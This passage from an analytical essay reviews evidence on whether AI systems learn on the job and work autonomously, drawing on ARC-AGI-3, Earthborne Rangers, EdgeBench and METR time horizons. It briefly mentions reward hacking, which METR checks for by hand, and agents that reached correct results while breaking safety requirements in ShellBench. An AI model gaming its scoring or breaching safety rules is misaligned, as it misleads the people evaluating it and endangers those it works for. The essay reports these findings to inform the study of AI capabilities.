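The Toolathlon result is the most impressive because its tasks include running servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable, completing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

This is good evidence that practice in one kind of office work can help in others. But Surge AI, which built the environment, employs all the researchers and has an interest in showing that its product works. The researchers attribute the improvement to the environment's realism, but they didn't compare it with a less realistic one. All the outside tests also involve using software tools, usually over several steps, so the model may have learned to search records carefully and check its work. That would help in many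 offices without making the model better at tasks such as judging a business plan.

Smaller studies suggest that how much training on one task helps with another depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model to bargain in one setting raised its score in another price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49. Training directly on the second negotiation raised it to 0.84, so training on the similar task gave about half the benefit. But training on the second negotiation had roughly no effect, on average, on five other social tasks, and training the model to arrange calendars made it worse at job interviews.

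*Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on a varied set of visual tasks helped a model with other visual tasks. Narrow training could hurt performance on them, because the model carried over a habit that had worked in one game but was wrong in the next. An AI that works alone would have to recognise when its usual approach no longer applies.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can test transfer to new tasks only indirectly, using tasks that are unlikely to resemble that data.

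In the first two versions of ARC, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays a game instead. It sees a grid, chooses an action and sees what happens. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or what the controls do, so it has to find out by experimenting and then plan a way to win.

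ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A model loses credit for levels it doesn't finish and for using more moves than the baseline, so the score is stricter than a count of wins. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

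When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. With those features, it needed on average about half as many moves per level as the human baseline.

### What the gap between the two scores means

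The software around a model, called a harness, shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can still see. According to OpenAI, the harness ARC Prize used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could write itself brief notes, but otherwise it had to work out the game again each turn.

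The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning. When the record gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the record with a shorter version that preserves what matters. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
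| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The model and the type of game were the same in both, so Astra could work out the games. Its difficulty in the standard harness was keeping what it had worked out. More reasoning helped there, probably because it let Astra recover some of what it had lost.

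The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is a very large improvement. Many reports use 99.9% for Astra instead, but that score came from a different harness than Sol's 7.8%. In OpenAI's own tests on the public games, keeping Sol's reasoning and using compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness partly because the harness treats every company's model alike. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter seems more relevant to whether AI can do a job, since an employer would use the memory features that come with the model, and people also remember their plans from one move to the next. But a job lasts much longer than one of these games, and choosing what to remember matters more in longer work.

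ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. One reason is that the games have fixed rules and goals, whereas a manager may have to decide what the goal should be. The number of moves is also only one measure of efficiency. Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but it cost much more. Its 62.7% run used about $26,000 of computing, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

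Astra's play is also evidence that it learned within each game. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of the controls. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote tools for the game it was playing. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A general model would have to build such tools on a larger scale in a field with no specialised system.

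### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether AI gets better at a task over many attempts, which is different from working out one game. The benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness. The game runs mostly on cards and requires little spatial reasoning, so weak visual perception isn't the main obstacle. People need two to four hours for the part that Epoch AI uses, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

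Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the usual setup. A model gets the rulebook, a map, a way to look up cards and a place to keep notes, and plays the same part of the game ten times. It has to discover the objectives for itself. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs, out of 21 objectives, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

In the first results, published in July 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Newer models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

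Much of the trouble came from fatigue, a rule under which obstacles and hostile creatures remove cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day, so they had much less time to complete objectives. They kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the threats around them, even after running out of cards on many days.

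The models also explored too little. Players choose their own deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI divides decks into 32 broad types, but the models tried few of them, even though most of their playthroughs didn't count.

Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Epoch AI concluded that AI was still "fairly limited" by what its training had covered, which favours the contingent explanation.

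### What changed by October

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the benchmark. It praised the game but thought the setup might hide some of the models' ability to learn. Models filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them. The auditor suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to know whether models could manage their own notes. That choice is sensible for judging unsupervised work, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what models could achieve with a better setup.

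Epoch AI adopted a better way to measure learning. It compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score in a separate run where it gets only two and must do its best immediately. The difference, which measures how much the extra practice helped, was negative or too small to distinguish from zero at the time of the audit.

Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play the same version of the game. Two dropped out early, and the best player completed all 21 objectives. The participants' experience with games, including this one, varied widely, so their average doesn't represent complete beginners.

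Then Astra's scores rose sharply. It had found a way to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue management and journey planning. The best human player had used the card too, and earlier models had played it without making full use of it. In September Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models.

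The ban makes the benchmark better at measuring what Epoch AI intended, but finding the trick was still an achievement. Someone who finds a legitimate shortcut at work has usually learned something useful. However, Epoch AI doesn't say whether Astra found the trick by practising or by reading the cards carefully at the start. A high score alone doesn't show learning, since a strong player may begin well. According to Epoch AI, the best models now score above the median human on average, and occasionally come close to the best human's score.

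The October results measure learning more directly. With ten playthroughs instead of two, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. These are real changes from July, but the evidence is still thin. Epoch AI now usually runs each experiment five times, and the largest gain across several models and settings is probably partly due to luck. Changing when compaction happened had earlier shifted the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 by 13.3 and 11.9 percentage points, or about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, which is as much as most leading models now gain from practice.

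### Learning curves over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, seems to contradict Epoch AI's discouraging result from the same month. It covers 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. A model works on each task for at least 12 hours. During that time it can test its work and submit versions to a separate program, which returns scores or comments based on checks the model can't see.

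The researchers tracked the best result so far. Progress on a single task was often irregular, with long periods of no improvement and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, though, it closely followed

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the model approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ says how abruptly it improves. If $\beta = 1$ and the model gets halfway in an hour, it reaches 75% of its maximum after three hours and 90% after nine. Each further gain takes much longer than the last.

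The almost perfect fit isn't strong evidence of learning, because a record of the best result so far can never fall and will rise through luck alone over repeated attempts. Several other S-shaped curves also fit nearly as well.

A more informative test by ByteDance compared continuous work with fresh starts on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and only the best one counted. Its progress over the 12 hours therefore can't all come from having more chances to get lucky.

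Some of the 6.9-point difference may still not come from learning. The continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its notes and the feedback it had received, and building on that work could raise its score even if the model had not become better at the task. EBR-bench is stricter because every game starts from the beginning, and only what the model has learned carries over. Learning is also easier on EdgeBench because it gives frequent feedback and a large share of its tasks are in programming and mathematics, where developers have given models the most practice. The same models could therefore improve steadily on EdgeBench and not at all on Epoch AI's board game.

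Feedback helped GPT-5.5 in one EdgeBench task, which was to reproduce the published analysis of the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its score noticeably, but the feedback showed which part of the analysis was weakest, and the model concentrated on that part. Over 12 hours its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

ByteDance also claims that models are learning faster, with the improvement they make in two hours doubling about every three months. It based this on 18 tasks where models scored similarly on their first attempt, which was meant to separate learning from prior knowledge. But those first scores averaged only about 7 out of 100, and models with very different abilities can look equal when nearly all of them score close to zero. The newer models may have improved more just because they were already better at programming.

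### Whether notes count as learning

In all these tests of practice, the model can keep what it learns only in its notes, its files or the part of the record it can still see. The useful test of learning, for judging whether AI can work alone, is whether the notes improve a fresh attempt. By this standard, Opus 5.5's gains at Earthborne Rangers count as learning.

But better notes alone couldn't have made the models experts, because they had trouble acting on good advice. The strategy guide was much better than anything they had written for themselves in July, and they still played badly with it. A person who practises a card game eventually sees a threat without looking up the advice, while a model that learns only through notes has to find and apply the right note every time.

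How much a model can see at once also matters. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could see up to a million word fragments instead of 200,000. It could keep files in both cases, but they evidently didn't fully make up for seeing less of the record directly. Similarly, Astra's notes didn't fully make up for this in ARC Prize's standard harness.

### Whether learning is itself a general ability

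*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple experiment that a model can have the information it needs and fail to use it. The model has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000, and after each guess it is told whether the number is higher or lower. It plays ten rounds and can see all the earlier ones, but it is not told that the answer is always one of the same three numbers.

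In a number-guessing game with a repeating pattern, halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses, but a player who noticed the pattern would need at most three. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly went back to halving the range. In another version, Gemini's first guess was 5,365, even though its output stated that the previous nine answers had all been between 1,461 and 2,278. In some games, giving the models the pattern made them do worse because they followed it too rigidly.

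None of these models is among the best now, so their failures may be out of date. A result about training is more lasting. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards success at one task at a time, so it doesn't reward a model for gathering information that would help with the next task. Mittal and colleagues instead rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for its total score over ten related tasks. At number guessing, this raised its total from 2.2 to 5.8 out of 10, while ordinary training raised it to 3.4.

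If learning from experience were a single general ability, a model that had acquired it in some games should use it in others. Mittal and colleagues tested this by training on three games and testing on a fourth:

| Game | Original model | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four games | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 | 12% |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 | 25% |
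| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 | 13% |
| Choosing the best candidate | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 | 2% |

The last column divides the gain from training on the other three games by the gain from training on all four. The average is about 13%, and part of that may be better play rather than better learning. In this model, at least, most of the ability to learn from experience had to be taught game by game, as the contingent explanation predicts. But three games is a very narrow training set, and training on hundreds of different games might teach something more general.

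That may have happened in the leading models. Their gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers rose from roughly zero in July to between two and five objectives in October. If developers hadn't trained them on similar games, this would favour the deep explanation, because the improvement would have carried over to a game the models weren't prepared for. But Epoch AI thought in July that focused training could probably raise scores, and the benchmark had been public for three months by October, so it's also possible that developers trained the models for it.

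Testing models on a second obscure game, kept secret until the day of the test, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If they improved as much with practice at that game as they now do at Earthborne Rangers, they would have acquired some general ability to learn on the job. If their gains fell back to zero, they would probably have learned only how to play Earthborne Rangers.

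## How long AI can work alone, and in which fields

Learning on the job matters most in long tasks, where a model has to remember what it has tried and notice when its approach isn't working. METR measures how long tasks can get before models start to fail, and most of its results come from software. Many people take these results as the best evidence that AI will soon work alone, but the same models are much less dependable at other kinds of work.

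### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR still calculates it in much the same way, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
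2. The model tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check any that look like reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

We can write the curve as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta = 1$, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour ones.

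A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. So the 88 hours that thousands of copies of OpenAI's model spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are not a time horizon.

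### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Someone who wants to leave an AI alone needs it to succeed much more than half the time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance in each hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of finishing a $t$-hour task is $0.9^t$, which falls to 50% at 6.6 hours but to 80% at only 2.1 hours. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant failure rate like this describes AI agents fairly well. Some other rates give:

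| Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 hours | 4.4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 2.1 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 3.1 hours | 1 hour | 3 minutes |

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is often wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

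Tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again can therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. If each attempt at those had a 50% chance of success, and someone could reliably recognise a correct result, three attempts would raise overall success from 50% to about 62%. Knowing in advance which tasks the model always gets right would help more, because an employer could safely hand those over.

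In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's headline results don't measure reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher reliability. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, which reflects the limits of the curve more than the model's ability. Marcus is right that nobody has shown how long a model can work at the reliability many employers would want.

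### The series up to GPT-6 Astra

The 50% horizon has grown enormously. Most of these figures come from the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
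| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on METR's newer tasks |

The Astra figure comes from METR's 20 November update, the study by Kinniment and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's first paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, perhaps shorter since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth, from 109 days to 89. The November figure works out at about 110 days, which is longer than the January estimate but almost the same as the estimate from the old tasks. All these estimates show rapid growth, but they aren't precise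 enough to show whether it slowed between January and November.

The individual results are uncertain too. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated their lengths instead of timing people doing them. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to tell how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

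The estimated growth rate depends heavily on Opus 4.6's true horizon. In a rough calculation that takes a work week as 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, doubling about every four months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was only 2.4 months. If it was 66 hours, Astra was no improvement, which seems very unlikely given its other results but is still inside the interval.

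The 80% horizon had not reached this ceiling. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, well within the range where METR had plenty of tasks, so it is better measured. It is also more useful for judging unsupervised work.

METR's November tasks include much longer ones, which should help distinguish the strongest models. But timing several people on a week-long task is expensive, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new lengths as estimates. An error in those estimates would directly affect Astra's horizon.

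Even so, the growth should be taken seriously because it has apparently exceeded Cotra's own forecast. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Astra apparently reached about 40 hours months before that date.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR gives models self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks leave out much of ordinary work. The original tasks involved no other people or agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences.

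METR itself scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder. No model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. His argument is good as a point about how much work AI could do in 2025, but weaker as an objection to the trend, because METR found that scores on the messier half were rising about as fast as scores on the rest.

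The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Task length can't explain these failures, because designing an evaluation takes a METR researcher no longer than a week-long software project. A more likely reason is that developers can't easily train models for this kind of work, since nobody can write a program to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is limited because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae notes.

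### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies' records of their own work are a better guide to how models cope with real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of its September report, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

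If the tasks are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The fit is crude because it uses only two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks.

A 40-hour horizon is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. Some of that gap comes from how METR times tasks, using paid contractors who have never seen the project before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's contractors 40 hours might therefore take the researcher who would normally do it four hours, which would remove most of the gap.

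The gap between Naam's time horizons and those inferred from benchmark scores remains at 80% reliability. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the best models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

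His comparison has weaknesses. The longer horizons are extrapolations from an index of benchmark scores, not measurements. He had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks, although he says this doesn't change his overall conclusions. Researchers also probably hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But a benchmark would have to understate an AI's abilities by a very large factor for one that is 80% reliable on 16-minute tasks to replace someone who works alone for a week.

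The success of AI agents at OpenAI also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences in task length may partly explain these rates, but software did worst even though it is the field where benchmarks make AI look strongest. Writing a self-contained program is evidently much easier than changing a large system that other people depend on.

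Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research group's work is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best models can do almost any intellectual job alone.

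### Computer use and office work

Models have also improved quickly at operating ordinary software. In the original 2024 OSWorld study, the best model completed about 12% of 369 tasks in real programs such as spreadsheets and browsers, while people completed about 72%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on a corrected version of the tasks.

Matching people on that test hasn't made models dependable assistants. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench's office workflows. ShellBench, a newer benchmark, tests personal tasks amid a realistic clutter of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and attempted fraud. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Astra scored highest but succeeded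 in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

The mistakes were often ones that a careful person would avoid. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. About 10% of attempts that got the right result still broke a safety requirement, so an employer who checked only the result would miss these violations.

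The surrounding software, or harness, made a large difference here too. One Meta model scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. ShellBench didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which may do better.

The same performance can look very good or rather poor depending on how it is scored. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time. With partial credit it scores 95%, but it meets all ten only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress and judging how much work a person would have left to do, but for unsupervised work, it matters more how often the model meets every requirement.

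OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on the partial-credit version of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. On a test of financial and business analysis, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. Its ordinary success rate on that test must lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and 91%, if every question is equally hard for it and its errors are random. A rate in that range would be good for an assistant but worrying for an analyst whose work nobody checks.

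### Rates of progress in different fields

Time horizons would be much better evidence about general AI if METR could measure them the same way in every field. METR's first attempt, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), used existing benchmarks, several of which had less reliable data than METR's own tasks. In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were mostly between one and a few hours and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

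METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 1,000-fold difference between two fields is about ten doublings. If horizons in both fields doubled every four months, the field with the shorter horizon would be more than three years behind.

It is also unclear whether the recent speed-up extends beyond a few fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It found no speed-up on another measure, in which models work without external tools, though there is little older data for that measure.

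In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The current rate is probably faster, because the estimate predates all of this year's models and hacking has a lot in common with programming.

| Field | Level | Rate of change | Comparable series of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
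| Well-specified software tasks | About a work week at 50% (November 2026) | Doubling every 3.6 months | Yes, from METR |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | About 2.2 hours at 50% (October 2026) | Doubling roughly every 5 months | Partly: the lengths are OpenAI's estimates |
| Cybersecurity | Not on METR's scale | Doubling every 8 months (to late 2025) | Partly, from the AI Security Institute |
| Computer use | About human level on OSWorld, full scoring (February 2026) | From 12% to 73% in two years | Only up to 2025 |
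| Everyday office and personal tasks | Fewer than half completed in all three runs (ShellBench) | Unknown | None |
| Research judgement | No useful evaluation designs (November 2026) | Unknown | None |
| Driving | Not on METR's scale | About 0.6 doublings a year (to 2025) | Only up to 2025 |
| Household robots | 26% on simulated chores, partial scoring (2025) | Unknown | None |

AI does best in the fields with the best data, because automatic scoring makes it possible both to track progress over a long period and to train models with reinforcement learning. If time horizons in poorly measured fields such as research judgement began to grow as fast as those in software, without developers buying training tasks for them, that would favour the view that general AI is close. Progress would look much more like a collection of separate skills if software horizons reached a year while judgement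 barely improved.

### Robots in homes and factories

A robot can already work for a whole day at one job. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. That month, another company, Figure, said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 11 months. The companies chose and prepared for these jobs and reported the results themselves, so the results show autonomy in narrow tasks, much like that of a chess engine.

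Robots have done worse when the range of tasks is wider. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge consisted of 50 household activities in a simulated home, many of which required the robot to move between rooms and handle several objects in sequence. The winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Simulation leaves out some difficulties of a real home.

These results are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But robot developers have no equivalent of the internet's billions of pages of text for teaching robots how objects feel and move. They have to collect much of the data with real machines, in real time, and a mistake can break something.

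### Whether physical work should count

Most definitions of AGI leave out robotics, including those from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The usual reasons are that a mind could be fully general without a capable body and that robotics is a separate engineering problem.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly. Her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of the field's common fallacies. She draws on research suggesting that people build even abstract ideas out of bodily experience, as when we describe affection as warmth. She also argues that human reasoning depends on emotions and social life, and that there is little evidence that a purely rational intelligence could work without them.

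Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that a system can do advanced intellectual work without a body. Models trained mostly on text have produced proofs that eluded mathematicians for decades. These models may rely indirectly on human bodily experience because people wrote the text, but if so, AI can get what it needs from that experience without having a body.

Mitchell's objection is stronger when applied to jobs. A site engineer notices that a wall looks wrong, and a doctor learns something from how a patient walks into the room. Social skills, such as calming an angry client or finding out what a manager really wants, matter even in work done entirely at a computer. Definitions that exclude physical work still include most of these skills, yet METR's original tasks involved no other people.

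How close general autonomous AI looks depends heavily on the standard used. AI already has a 50% chance of completing a week-long, well-specified software task. At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview could complete tasks of up to 3 hours 6 minutes in the spring of 2026. That length would have to double 3.7 times to reach 40 hours, which would take until the middle of 2027 at one doubling every 3.6 months.

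Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI would have to double about 7.2 times. That would take until the end of 2028 at the same rate, or until late 2029 at one doubling every five months. It would take longer if he is right that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly. Household work has no data series to extrapolate, so any date is mostly guesswork.

The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", doesn't exclude physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Measured by wages, an AI that could do all of them would fall slightly short of "most" unless it also did much of the desk work in other jobs.
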